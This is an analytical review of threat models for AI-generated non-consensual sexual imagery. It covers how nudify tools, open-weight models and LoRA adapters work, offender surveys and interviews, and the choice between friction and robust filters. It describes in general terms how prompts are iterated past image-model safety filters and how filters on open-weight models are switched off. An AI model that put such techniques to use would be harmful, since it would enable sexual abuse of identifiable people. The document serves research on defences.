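# What research on offenders implies for threat models of sexual image generation without consent

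## Sexual images made with AI without consent, and what a threat model is

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual imagery made or shared without the consent of the person shown. It may be a real photo that an ex-partner shares or a picture of a scene that never took place. Synthetic NCII is NCII that is generated or altered with AI and shows a real, identifiable person. The term excludes sexual images of invented people and Photoshop collages made without AI, though such a collage may hurt the person shown just as much.

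Image-based sexual abuse is the wider category. It covers the conduct of taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) explains that scholars adopted the term to replace "revenge porn", which presumes a motive many offenders don't have. An offender is anyone who has made, shared or threatened to share NCII, whether or not they have faced legal action.

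Studies define "intimate" differently. *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a broad definition that includes nakedness, sexual activity, sexual poses and underwear in a compromising position. Other researchers use "explicit" instead, which is narrower. Women have objected to photos altered to show them in a bikini, which are hardly explicit and only arguably intimate. The labels vary too. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on how generative AI affects investigations of this abuse, gives four competing acronyms for the sharing of real images, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list at least seven more terms for the synthetic kind. Two surveys may therefore report different rates because their questions covered different things.

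Newspapers mostly write "deepfake pornography", a phrase that many researchers avoid. Activists object that "pornography" falsely implies consent and legitimacy, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026); "child pornography" fell out of use for a similar reason. Some scholars keep the word on purpose, to stress what the images are for. "Deepfake" also covers cloned voices and fake political speeches, and it suggests a fake good enough to fool people, which many synthetic NCII images are not. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) points out that many tools stamp their own output as fake, and that such images still damage people's health, reputations and relationships.

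When the person shown is a child, the image is also child sexual abuse material, and consent is irrelevant because US law forbids any sexually explicit depiction of a minor. When the person is an adult, a viewer or filter cannot tell from the picture whether they agreed. Ding and Suresh criticise official guidance that conflates the two kinds of image. Tools for finding child abuse material can use law-enforcement databases of known images, but a comparable database for adults is much harder to build.

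### A short history

People faked nudes of others long before AI, with darkroom composites and later with Photoshop, but it took skill and patience. In 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted synthetic videos of celebrities in sexual acts, and more than 90,000 people joined a forum for similar material before Reddit banned it in early 2018. An undressing app followed in 2019. Ding and colleagues report that it had over 95,000 active users and that it failed on photos of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. In 2022 the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator that anyone could download. In December 2025 users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Between 2017 and 2025, the effort needed to make such images fell to almost nothing. The targets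 were still overwhelmingly women and girls, but by then offenders were targeting classmates and colleagues as well as celebrities.

### How the models work

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to a very large number of pictures until nothing recognisable remains in them, and teach a neural network to remove the noise a little at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description (the prompt).

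The same process can edit a photo. The program adds some noise to the original, leaving the broad shapes intact, and then removes the noise to produce a different image. Inpainting changes only one region, which the model fills with something that fits the surroundings. This helps explain nudify tools, which are apps, websites or bots that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual image. The tool has no information about the body under the clothes, so it invents one that suits the pose and lighting. The face stays real, so other people recognise the person.

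Who controls the model matters as much as how it works. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed models from open-weight ones. People use a closed model through the developer's website or programming interface, so the developer can refuse requests, check outputs and ban accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training. The developer can release the model with a filter, but the person running it can switch the filter off.

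They can also retrain it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to make it better at one thing. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on photos of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Fine-tuning a large model used to require expensive hardware, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made it cheap. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, stored as a pair of thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 needs two matrices of 1,000 × 8, or 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The result is a LoRA adapter, a small file that a user loads alongside the main model. It can let the model reproduce a painting style or a particular person's likeness, and its maker can share it with strangers as easily as any other file.

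### What a threat model is

A threat model is a statement of who might misuse a system, what they want, what they can do and what harm follows. Engineers use it to choose defences because they can't defend a system against everyone at once.

For synthetic NCII, it helps to separate six parts: the actor, their aim, their skill, their resources (time, money and equipment), their opportunity (such as a photo within reach and a tool that will accept it), and the harm to the person shown. A change in any one of these can change which defence is worth having. Fast removal of the image helps if the aim is to humiliate someone in front of a whole school. If the aim is private sexual use, the actor may never share the image, so a removal service would have nothing to remove.

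Official guidance is similar. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, lists NCII with biological weapons and cyberattacks among the harms that developers should plan for. It recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model, describing who the actor is, what task the model would help with, how the actor would use it, and how harm would come about. It also says that risk depends on people's motives, resources and constraints as well as on the model, and that developers should consider how many such people there may be. A handful of capable people may be the whole problem for a biological weapon, but for synthetic NCII the number of people willing to make it could matter more than the ability of any one of them.

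### The attacker in security research

Much research on the security of machine learning assumes a skilled, patient attacker who searches systematically for inputs that the system gets wrong. In the classic case, called an adversarial example, the attacker changes the pixels of a picture so slightly that no human would notice, but the software mistakes one object for another. In some papers the attacker has a full copy of the model, while in others the attacker can only query it repeatedly.

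For an image generator, the same attacker is someone who tries many differently worded prompts against a safety filter and keeps the ones that get through. Testers who imitate this attacker usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which a model produces content it is meant to refuse.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences against adversarial examples had mostly studied "toy games" with no tie to any specific security concern. They proposed that researchers spell out the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted moves, and then show that such an attacker plausibly exists. One of their examples is an offender who wants to post compromising pictures of a particular person and get them past a social network's automatic filter. This offender can alter the image in obvious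 ways, as long as people can still tell who is in it.

Gilmer and colleagues were thinking of real photos and upload filters, several years before image generators became common. But one of their tests also applies well to image generators. If an attacker has an easier way to reach the goal than making the system err, the research may be missing something important about security.

Later work supports the same view. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers get by with simple tactics, and that threat models should take account of what an attack costs. The title refers to the calculus that a sophisticated attacker uses to find the most damaging change to an input. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) compares the six most studied attacks with the way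 organisations use AI, because the threats in academic papers don't always match the risks in practice. Neither paper is about sexual images, so they support only a general suspicion.

### The pupil with an app

A pupil can save a classmate's photo from social media, upload it to a nudify app and get a fake nude back within minutes. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 tally of nearly 90 schools and 600 students around the world affected by such cases, which includes only those that came to light.

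The pupil differs from the researcher's attacker in almost every part of the threat model. The pupil has almost no skill or budget, but does have opportunity in the form of a classmate's face, an audience who knows her, and an app built for the purpose. The app has no filter to defeat and often needs no prompt. Ding and Suresh make this point against two standard safeguards, keyword blocking and tests with adversarial prompts. Both assume a model that takes written instructions, but a nudify tool may take only a photo. By Gilmer and colleagues' test, the pupil has an easier way to get the image than defeating a model's safeguards.

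Research on domestic abuse encountered the same blind spot earlier. In *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues spoke with 39 survivors of partner violence and 50 professionals in New York. They found that many abusers used the ordinary screens and menus of a victim's phone or account, or installed a ready-made spying app. They called an abuser who uses those ordinary menus a "UI-bound adversary" (UI for user interface), and argued that common threat models fail to anticipate such a person. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) cites a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security that found 29 types of attacker but almost no mention of domestic abusers. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) makes the same criticism about connected health devices.

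The abusers in Freed and colleagues' study often owned the victim's phone or knew her passwords, while the pupil needs only a picture. But both have little technical skill, are close to the victim and rely on tools that already work.

The sophisticated attacker still matters. A filter that withstands a determined expert will probably also withstand a bored teenager, so testing against the expert errs on the safe side. One person who finds a way past a safeguard can also post it for thousands of others. The app that the pupil uses was itself built by a tool supplier, meaning a person who builds, adapts, teaches or sells the means of making synthetic NCII. A threat model that included only the pupil would leave out the people who make the pupil's offence easy.

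Still, developers have limited effort to put into defences, and the expert and the pupil call for different ones. A developer worried about the expert will work on filters that hold up under thousands of attempts. If most offenders resemble the pupil, friction might achieve more, because a casual offender uses a ready-made tool and gives up if the task takes much time, money or skill. A safeguard adds friction when it makes misuse require more time, money, skill or exposure without making it impossible. Freed and colleagues suggested something close to this when they asked designers to keep systems easy for legitimate users and make them worse for abusers.

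One objection to adding friction is displacement, meaning that an offender blocked from one tool moves to another. If the move takes thirty seconds, the friction achieves very little. How much friction helps therefore depends on how many offenders are casual, what they are after, and how readily they switch.

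## How many people make or share these images, and who they are

No register exists of people who make synthetic NCII, so researchers estimate their number by surveying a few hundred or a few thousand people and counting those who say they have done it. The estimates range from under 2% of adults to more than half of American teenagers, though the higher figure comes from a careless reading of one study. Most of the variation comes from what the researchers asked and whom they asked, and some probably comes from false answers.

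### The main survey of adults

The most useful study is *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse: Perpetration and consumption across three regions* (2026), by Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and three co-authors. The market research company Sago recruited 7,231 people from its online panels, about 2,400 each in Australia, the UK and the US. According to Hedrih's article on the psychology news site PsyPost, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026), the researchers picked those countries because of evidence of heavy "deepfake porn" traffic there. The study's rates may therefore be higher than those in countries with less of that traffic.

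In one survey question, respondents reported how many times, since turning 18, they had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual ..." of another adult without permission. Overall, 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share such an image and that it involved AI. Döring and Le (2026) cite the same figure.

A further 1.4% had done one of these things with images altered without AI, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved. Another 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that did not exist, and no safeguard on an image model could have prevented those threats.

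The wording also covers only what respondents did as adults to other adults. The 3.2% therefore excludes pupils who nudify classmates' photos and adults who make sexual images of children.

Hedrih's country figures are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 3.2%. They are 6.1% for the UK, 3.5% for Australia and 2.6% for the US, which average 4.1% with samples of equal size.

The likely explanation is weighting by population. Umbach's group did this in its previous survey, which *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes. The US has roughly 260 million adults, the UK 54 million and Australia 21 million. Weighting the countries in proportion gives (260 × 2.6 + 54 × 6.1 + 21 × 3.5) / 335, or 3.2%.

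If the researchers did that, the headline figure mostly reflects the US, whose respondents make up a third of the sample but more than three-quarters of the weight. For planning in the UK, a better starting point is 6.1%, nearly double the headline figure. It isn't clear why British adults would offend at more than twice the American rate when they can reach the same apps, but a difference between the two countries' panels may explain part of the gap.

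### Has the number gone up?

In May and June 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries using an earlier questionnaire from the same group. The countries were Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the US. Umbach and colleagues found that 1.8% of respondents said they had made, shared or threatened to share "deepfake pornography". Taken separately, 1.0% said they had made it, 1.0% had threatened to share it and 0.7% had shared it.

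The two surveys measured different things, so the difference between 1.8% and 3.2% doesn't show that offending nearly doubled. The 2023 survey counted respondents only if they reported an experience with digitally altered images, then said the image was a video, and then said the video was a deepfake. A man who used a nudify tool to make a still image from a colleague's photo would have been excluded at the second step.

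The surveys also covered a different mix of countries. The earlier one included Belgium, whose rate of 0.3% lowered its overall figure, and the later one did not. Australia and the US were in both. The Australian rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%, while the American rate was 2.6% both times, even though the later survey also counted still images, which alone should have raised it.

Each country's sample contained only a few dozen offenders, so sampling error could easily hide real growth. Umbach and colleagues expected rates to rise as the tools became easier to use. Still, these two surveys are weak evidence that the share of adults who offend has risen much. They also can't show whether each offender now makes far more images, which would matter just as much to the people depicted.

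In an older survey of about 6,100 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, a much higher share, about 8%, admitted to this kind of abuse. But that survey counted any digitally altered sexual image, including ones made in Photoshop. Adding up all the categories in the 2026 survey to match that definition gives a total of at most 5.4%. The age limits may explain some of the remaining gap, since younger people report more offending and the older survey left out everyone over 64.

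Synthetic images were also a small part of image-based sexual abuse as a whole, at least in 2023. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which covers the victims' side of the ten-country survey, found that 22.6% of adults had experienced some form of such abuse, while only 2.2% reported deepfake videos of themselves.

The figures for offenders show a similar gap. According to an abstract on Rebecca Umbach's staff page at Google Research, 4.8% of adults in the same ten countries had threatened to share someone's intimate images, but only 1.0% had made that threat with a deepfake video. Some people in the larger group would presumably use a fake if they had no real picture, and a good fake-image tool lets them do so.

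### Who offends, and against whom

Men and younger adults report more offending in nearly every survey. In the ten-country survey, 1.5% of men and 0.6% of women said they had made a deepfake sexual video of someone, but the difference between men and women in sharing was small enough that it could be due to chance. Men were 1.43 times as likely as women to admit making threats involving any intimate image, and LGBTQ+ respondents were 2.51 times as likely as others.

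The 2026 survey also found higher rates among non-white respondents and people with disabilities. People with less education seemed to offend more, but that link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, as did the racial gap in the UK. These differences don't help much in choosing defences. Even in a group with double the average rate, more than nine in ten people have never offended, and the developer of an image model usually doesn't know a user's race, education or disability status.

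The relationship between offender and target is more useful for threat models. In 2026 offenders most often named a current or former sexual partner as the target. In Google Research's abstract, victims of threats also most often named a partner or ex as the person responsible. An offender like this doesn't need to hunt for photos, and may well have real intimate images to use if the tool refuses.

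Respondents in *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), who appear to be the same 7,231 people, judged invented scenarios. They rated synthetic NCII of an intimate partner, the target offenders choose most often, as less acceptable than synthetic NCII of a celebrity. They also rated images for private use as less bad than images meant for distribution.

Two survey results on victims' gender conflict with the other evidence. Among people who had shared synthetic NCII in the 2026 survey, 56% said they had shared images of men and 41% images of women. Men in the ten-country survey also reported more victimisation than women did. Yet Umbach and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were sexual images of women, mostly actors and musicians. In the 134 Reddit posts on the subject that Döring and Le analysed, the offenders were mainly men, while victims and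 bystanders were mostly women, often from the offender's own circle.

Several things could explain this discrepancy. Public websites hold only what people chose to publish, so they miss fake nudes that a man sends to his friends as a joke about another friend, and pictures that blackmailers hold back to threaten men. Celebrities don't fill in panel surveys. These explanations are all plausible, and together they suggest that men are targets more often than a count of public videos would imply. But respondents who click at random would also pick "man" about half the time, and in a group this small a few of them could shift the figure, so it isn't enough to conclude that men are the main targets.

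### The reasons they give

People who had made synthetic NCII most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off. People who had shared it most often said they did so for fun or as a joke. These answers fit what one would expect from casual offenders, and they suggest that friction could deter them, because someone who is merely curious has little reason to spend hours getting past an obstacle.

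A substantial minority gave worse reasons. Of those who made images, 22% said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, as did 26% of those who shared them. Financial gain was a reason for 12% of makers and 20% of sharers. These people have something to gain from persisting, but the survey didn't measure how hard they would try, so we can't tell from it what share would give up at the first refusal.

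People also tend to report motives that make them look better. "It was a joke" is easier to tick than "I wanted to hurt her", and both may be true of the same act. The numbers are also small. Going by the country rates, about 300 of the 7,231 respondents had offended, and fewer had shared an image. Interviews such as those in Flynn, Powell and colleagues' *Sexualized deepfake abuse* (2025) can reveal more about motives than a questionnaire with a fixed list.

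Viewers far outnumber offenders. In the 2026 survey, 18% of respondents (29% of men and 8% of women) had deliberately looked at AI-generated sexual images of celebrities, influencers or ordinary people. Most said they looked out of curiosity, and the next most common reasons were sexual gratification and amusement. Men were more likely to report feeling amused or aroused, while women more often reported disgust at the creator or empathy for the person shown.

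In the ten-country survey, only 6.2% had viewed celebrity deepfakes and 2.9% deepfakes of ordinary people. The difference is again partly due to the questions, because YouGov asked about viewing only if respondents already knew at least a little about deepfake pornography (28% of the total) and counted everyone else as not having viewed any. If the 18% figure is roughly right, then for every person who has made or shared such images, about five others have looked for them. They are possible offenders as well as an audience, though viewing alone doesn't make someone an offender in the sense used here.

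### Teenagers

Surveys of teenagers need more careful reading because many count three kinds of conduct together: nudifying a selfie, nudifying a partner's photo with the partner's agreement, and nudifying a classmate's photo without the classmate's knowledge. US law may treat all three resulting images as child sexual abuse material, but only the third is synthetic NCII.

*Teens in the AI Era* (2026) is the largest of the recent American surveys. The firm Burson conducted it for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on media, and surveyed 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025. It found that 8% had made AI-generated sexual content and 9% had shared some. 11% of boys had made it, compared with 4% of girls.

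The survey's broad definition covered nudes, pornography, and people in revealing clothes or suggestive poses, and it included cartoon characters. The survey also did not separate content made with consent from content made without it. So the share of teenagers who admitted making NCII must be below 8%, possibly well below.

It also found that 63% of the 231 people who answered said the content showed "themselves or people they know personally". The 231 included teenagers who had not made any of this content but knew somebody who had, so the figure is not a share of creators. Respondents could choose several answers, and 51% named fictional characters, 36% peers, friends or other people they knew, 27% current or former partners, and 22% themselves.

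Most of these teenagers seem to disapprove of the practice. Among those who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 82% agreed that making it without the person's permission should be illegal. But 23% agreed that it is less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

The highest figures by far come from *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026). The survey company Qualtrics gave Steel's questionnaire to American teenagers in January 2025 and collected 557 usable responses. The abstract reports that 55.3% had created at least one image with nudification tools. According to the results section, this is the share who had used such a tool on a picture of themselves, so it does not mean that most American teenagers have undressed somebody without consent. Steel also asked about images of peers made without permission and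 found that boys made more of them, but the article's main text gives no overall rate.

The 55% figure is hard to believe even as a measure of self-made images. Steel cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which 14.8% of young people had sent sexual pictures of themselves by any means. Common Sense Media's survey, conducted ten months later, covered a wider range of AI content but found only 8%, about a seventh of 55%. Parental caution could have lowered that figure, since parents handed their own device to the teenager, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

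For Steel's survey, Qualtrics showed the consent form to 9,098 parents, and 967 agreed. Families who agree to a survey about sexual images may differ from the other 89%, in an unknown direction. More worrying, 936 people recruited as teenagers started the survey, and 264 of them, more than a quarter, gave an age outside the 13 to 17 range. Steel rightly removed them, but some of those who remained may not have been teenagers either. The survey also found no differences by age in any activity, which would be odd for sexual behaviour between 13 and 17.

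Victims' reports provide another check. In Steel's survey, 36.3% said somebody had made such an image of them without consent. Three months earlier, Burson had surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a report by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. Among the 13- to 17-year-olds, 6% said they had been victims of deepfake nudes and 10% said they personally knew a victim. Both surveys covered the same ages in the same country at nearly the same time, so 6% and 36% can't both be right.

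An Australian study found a lower figure still. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a national survey of adolescents. According to *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a notice on Australian politician Kate Chaney's website, at least 4% of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had.

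Asking teenagers whether they know someone who has made or shared these images gives a fair idea of how many have come across the practice, but not of how many offend. If one boy in a year group of 200 makes fake nudes of three girls and everyone finds out, half a percent of the year has offended and 1.5% are victims, but all 200 can truthfully say that they know someone involved. In Common Sense Media's survey, 13% of respondents knew someone who had made AI sexual content, and 22% knew someone who had shared it.

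### Errors in what people admit

When a behaviour is rare, overcounting can distort survey estimates more than undercounting. Someone rushing through a paid survey may misread the question or tick boxes at random. People also lie on surveys about sex and crime, and are usually assumed to underreport. Thorn warns that stigma may lead to undercounting, and Umbach and colleagues make a similar point about people who decline to take part.

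Suppose that 100 of 10,000 surveyed adults, or 1%, have offended. If 70% of them admit it and 2% of the other 9,900 wrongly report offending, the survey will have 70 true reports and 198 false ones. The resulting estimate is 268 offenders, or about 2.7%, which is nearly three times the true rate even though 30% of the real offenders hid what they did. About three in four of the people counted as offenders have never offended.

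If the true rate is *t*, the share of offenders who admit it is *a*, and the share of everyone else who wrongly tick the box is *w*, the survey will show *ta* + (1 − *t*)*w*. The table uses this formula to work back from the 3.2% in the 2026 survey to the true rate, still assuming that 70% of offenders admit it.

| Non-offenders who wrongly tick the box | True share of offenders if the survey shows 3.2% |
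|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 0.3% |

A small change in carelessness thus moves the answer from one adult in 22 to one in several hundred.

Survey firms try to screen out careless respondents. YouGov checked for bots and for people who answered too fast, and its staff read the free-text answers. Only 0.3% of Belgian respondents reported any deepfake offence, so even if all of those reports were false, the false-report rate there was roughly 0.3%, far below the 2% in the example. In that survey, someone clicking at random would have had to give particular answers to several questions in a row to be counted as an offender. However, panels differ between countries and companies, so a good result from YouGov's Belgian panel doesn't show that Sago's panels in the later survey were as reliable.

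False answers also distort estimates of who offends. If 90% of real offenders are men and careless respondents are half men and half women, then with the mix in the example, only about 60% of the people who ticked the box would be men. The gender gap in these surveys may therefore be smaller than the real one. For small groups, false answers can instead exaggerate differences. A person who ticks boxes at random will tend to claim both an uncommon characteristic and an uncommon offence, so the two will look related. This could explain some of the higher rates among people with disabilities, though nobody has shown that it does.

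The three countries in the 2026 survey have about 335 million adults between them. The lowest rate in the table, 0.3%, would be about a million people, and 3.2% would be nearly 11 million. These figures count people who have done it at least once since turning 18, not people who do it every year, and they include some who only made a threat. The uncertainty matters less for a threat model than it first seems, because even a million people are far too many to deal with one by one.

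### What police figures can add

Police data are not distorted by survey respondents who tick the wrong box. But a case enters the data only if the victim finds out that the image exists and reports it, and the police then take the case on and work out who made the image.

Offenders differ a great deal in how likely they are to come to the attention of the police. A boy who sends fake nudes of a classmate to a group chat leaves dozens of witnesses who all know his name, while a man who makes such pictures of a colleague and keeps them on his laptop leaves none. If most suspects in a country's police figures were teenagers, as could easily happen, that would be good evidence that many teenagers offend in ways that come to light, but it would not show that most offenders are teenagers.

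Arrest figures also depend on the law and how hard police enforce it. South Korea allows up to three years in prison just for viewing NCII, according to Umbach and colleagues, while most of the ten countries they surveyed had no law against synthetic NCII in 2023. A country without such a law will record no suspects for synthetic NCII, however many people make or share it. When police open a special unit or a school scandal fills the news, more victims come forward, and the number of suspects can jump within months even if the number of offenders hasn't changed.

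## What offenders say about how and why they did it

In June 2024 the criminologist Asher Flynn and three colleagues interviewed ten people in Australia who had made synthetic NCII, and fifteen victims. Their article, *Sexualized deepfake abuse*, appears to be the first peer-reviewed study based on interviews with such offenders. Apart from multiple-choice survey answers, most other evidence on motives comes from older interviews about real images and from anonymous Reddit posts.

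Offenders are hard to find, so the team used a recruitment company, which sent invitations to people in its database who had agreed to hear about research. Thirty-three people said they qualified, and 25 gave interviews for a small payment. They spoke over Zoom, by voice only, for 48 minutes on average. Men interviewed the male participants where possible, because the team had found in earlier projects that male offenders tell male interviewers more.

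The offenders were eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, with an average age of 37, so the study does not cover school pupils who use apps to make sexual images of others without consent. Some adults may also have chosen not to take part because the Australian government was debating a federal law against sharing such images at the time.

### How they made the images and where they sent them

One offender searched Google, found a website and uploaded a picture. Another used a nudify app. A third edited photos with an ordinary face-editing app and, for videos, used a friend's paid subscriptions to more elaborate apps. Several said it was easy, and one found the ease "quite scary". Flynn and colleagues concluded that the task took little skill or training.

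All ten had shared what they made, usually by private message. They sent the images to the victim, to the victim's friends and family, or to their own friends. One man posted fakes of his ex-partner in WhatsApp groups, some with as many as 50 members. He had thought of using pornography sites to damage her career, but decided against it. Others used social media or dating apps, and one had pictures printed on T-shirts.

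The victims said the images had spread more widely. They had found fakes of themselves on Reddit, Facebook and free pornography sites, and one learned at work that someone had opened an OnlyFans account in her name.

### Money, curiosity, revenge and approval

Flynn and colleagues identified four motives, and offenders and victims did not report the same ones.

Only victims mentioned money, and four of the fifteen victims described something like sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to release sexual images unless the victim pays. A stranger tried to get one man to undress on a video call, but he refused and ended the call. The stranger then turned a shirtless photo from the man's Facebook page into a fake nude, demanded money, and sent the image to at least one of his friends when he didn't pay. A woman had a friendly, non-sexual call with someone she had met on Facebook and received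 fake images and threats soon afterwards.

No offender in the study admitted to extortion like this, but that probably reflects how participants were recruited more than how common extortion is. A professional extorter may live in another country and has little reason to join an Australian research panel, or to describe a continuing crime to a professor for a small fee. In the 2026 survey of three countries, some makers did give financial gain as a reason. A threat model based only on offender interviews would leave extorters out.

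Only offenders, not victims, mentioned curiosity as a motive. They wanted to see what the software could do, and one described a small godlike thrill at having made something. Curiosity was most common among those over 35, who had grown up without such tools. Victims couldn't be expected to report it, since they learn of the image only when someone uses it against them or shows it to others. Curiosity is also a comfortable motive to admit. It was rarely an offender's only motive, and it better explains why someone would make a first image than why they would then send it to other people.

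Both groups described attempts to cause harm, and the person responsible was always a partner, an ex-partner or someone whose romantic interest the victim had not returned. One man set up profiles on three dating apps in the name of the ex who had left him, and put fake nudes in private folders that he opened to anyone who got in touch. He had taken the source photos from his ex's Facebook page and avoided any that could be traced to him. Another man, after a relationship with an employee ended, sent fakes of her to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. He called this out of character and said he had felt out of control with anger, though he had known at the time that it might hurt her.

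Approval from friends was the other motive that both groups described. One man made fake pictures and videos of his friends having sex with other men, to embarrass them at stag parties. Another made fakes of a friend whom the group already teased for seeming gay. A woman whose classmate had made fakes of her thought he did it to make his friends laugh. Jokes like these may explain some of the cases in which survey respondents said they had targeted men.

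Seven of the ten had also abused real images. One man told the interviewer that both kinds earned him praise from his friends, who congratulated him on the conquest when he passed round a real nude of a woman he had slept with, and asked how he had done it when he showed them a fake. If an image model had refused these seven, they would still have had real photos to share, though perhaps not of the same people.

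### Images that nobody else was meant to see

Sexual gratification is not among the four motives, which is surprising for a study of sexual images. It is probably missing because everyone in the sample had shared their images, and because few people would tell a stranger in a Zoom interview that they masturbate to fake nudes of their friends. Some Reddit users, who write under pseudonyms, do say this.

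The 134 posts in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) came from 54 Reddit forums. Offenders wrote 30 of them, victims wrote 43, and bystanders, meaning people who had found or been shown the images, wrote the other 61. The offender and victim were current or former friends or acquaintances in half of the 134 cases and strangers in more than a quarter. Fifty-four of the bystanders were writing about their own current or former partner. These bystanders were typically women who had found files on a boyfriend's phone or laptop.

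The two researchers then read seven of the discussions closely, and in five the offender's main aim was sexual gratification. In one, a young man had put the face of a woman he liked onto a pornographic performer's body after a romantic rejection. He wrote that he had neither shared nor kept the result, and that guilt had brought him close to suicide. Commenters mostly comforted him and advised him to learn from it.

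In another, a man who made sexual images and videos of his female friends called the habit addictive and said he had given up ordinary pornography for it. Many people replied to ask which tool he used. Some commenters named apps and explained how to get similar results, which made them minor suppliers of tools.

Le and Döring did not screen out invented posts, and they chose discussions that had drawn many comments, so the most dramatic stories may be over-represented. The posts are still good evidence that some people make these images only for themselves, but they don't show how many do. A removal service has nothing to take down in such cases, so the only safeguards that could have affected them are those on the tool or anything that might have deterred the person beforehand.

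### What offenders admit and what the police see

Several years before nudify apps spread, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, funded interviews about image-based sexual abuse. For *Understanding the attitudes and motivations of adults who engage in image-based abuse*, Mortreux, Kellard and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 adults they class as offenders, although two had only been accused and one reported only having thought about committing such abuse. They also interviewed 12 frontline workers, including police, defence lawyers, psychologists and people who run courses for violent men. Almost all the images discussed were real.

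Offenders and frontline workers described very different behaviour. Offenders tended to talk about showing a friend a nude that a dating match had sent them, or passing round pictures of people they knew. Only two had used images against a partner or ex. One had shared a picture after a bad break-up, and the other had threatened to during an argument. The frontline workers talked about men who used images to punish or control a woman who had left, often alongside stalking and physical violence, and about adults who tricked children into sending nudes.

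Offenders who volunteer for interviews admit to milder acts, while police and psychologists see the cases serious enough to reach them. Typical offending presumably falls between the two, but we can't tell where from sixteen interviews. The same bias must affect Flynn and colleagues' ten offenders, none of whom had faced any legal penalty. Extortion was again almost absent, and Mortreux and colleagues found only one case.

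Few of the 16 had known that what they did was illegal. A man who had sent a friend a sexual video of his then-wife suspected it might be, but thought there was almost no chance that the clip would spread any further. The offender who had threatened a partner knew that sending the pictures could be a crime, but not that threatening to send them could be.

Mortreux and colleagues found little remorse among offenders. Those who had been caught dwelt on how the investigation had hurt them, and others said that they had shown the picture to only a few friends, or that the victim should never have sent it.

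### Excuses and friends

Criminologists call such excuses techniques of neutralisation. In 1957 Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that most people who break rules still believe in them, and so need a reason why the rule doesn't apply this time. They listed five techniques: denying responsibility, denying that anyone was hurt, claiming that the victim deserved it or doesn't count as one, attacking those who object, and appealing to a higher loyalty such as friendship.

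One of the men in *Sexualized deepfake abuse* belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people took from her OnlyFans account sexual pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend, then edited and circulated them. He thought that people who don't want something out there shouldn't put it there, and the group agreed that she was "fair game". Selling some sexual pictures to subscribers is not consent to strangers making others, but denying that she was a victim let him call the whole thing immature and harmless.

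Flynn and colleagues found that offenders often recognised this kind of abuse as harmful in general but made an exception for their own case. If so, telling people that synthetic NCII is harmful may achieve little, because they already agree. A message that names the excuse ("it was only a joke", "she posted the photo herself") might be more effective, though none of these studies tested such a message.

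The excuses offenders give in interviews may not explain why they offended. Sykes and Matza meant excuses to explain how a person comes to offend, but an interviewer hears them afterwards, when the person has a reputation to protect and may have invented them for the interview. Playing down the harm also isn't unique to offenders, since some victims in the study did it too, and one called what had happened a stupid joke that went too far.

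The other theory that Flynn and colleagues draw on is male peer support, which Walter DeKeseredy proposed in 1988 to explain why some men abuse women. According to the theory, these men have friends who hold beliefs that excuse the abuse and who encourage, advise or pressure them to join in. The man whose friends asked how he had made his fakes is a clear example. He said that they were in awe and that nobody told him not to send the pictures. He thought they were admiring his skill and had nothing against women.

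His case complicates the argument for safeguards that make fakes harder to produce. If friends admire a fake because it looks hard to make, such a safeguard could raise the prestige of the one person in the group who still manages to make one. This is a guess based on one man's account, and the prestige may fade anyway once everybody knows that an app makes the fakes.

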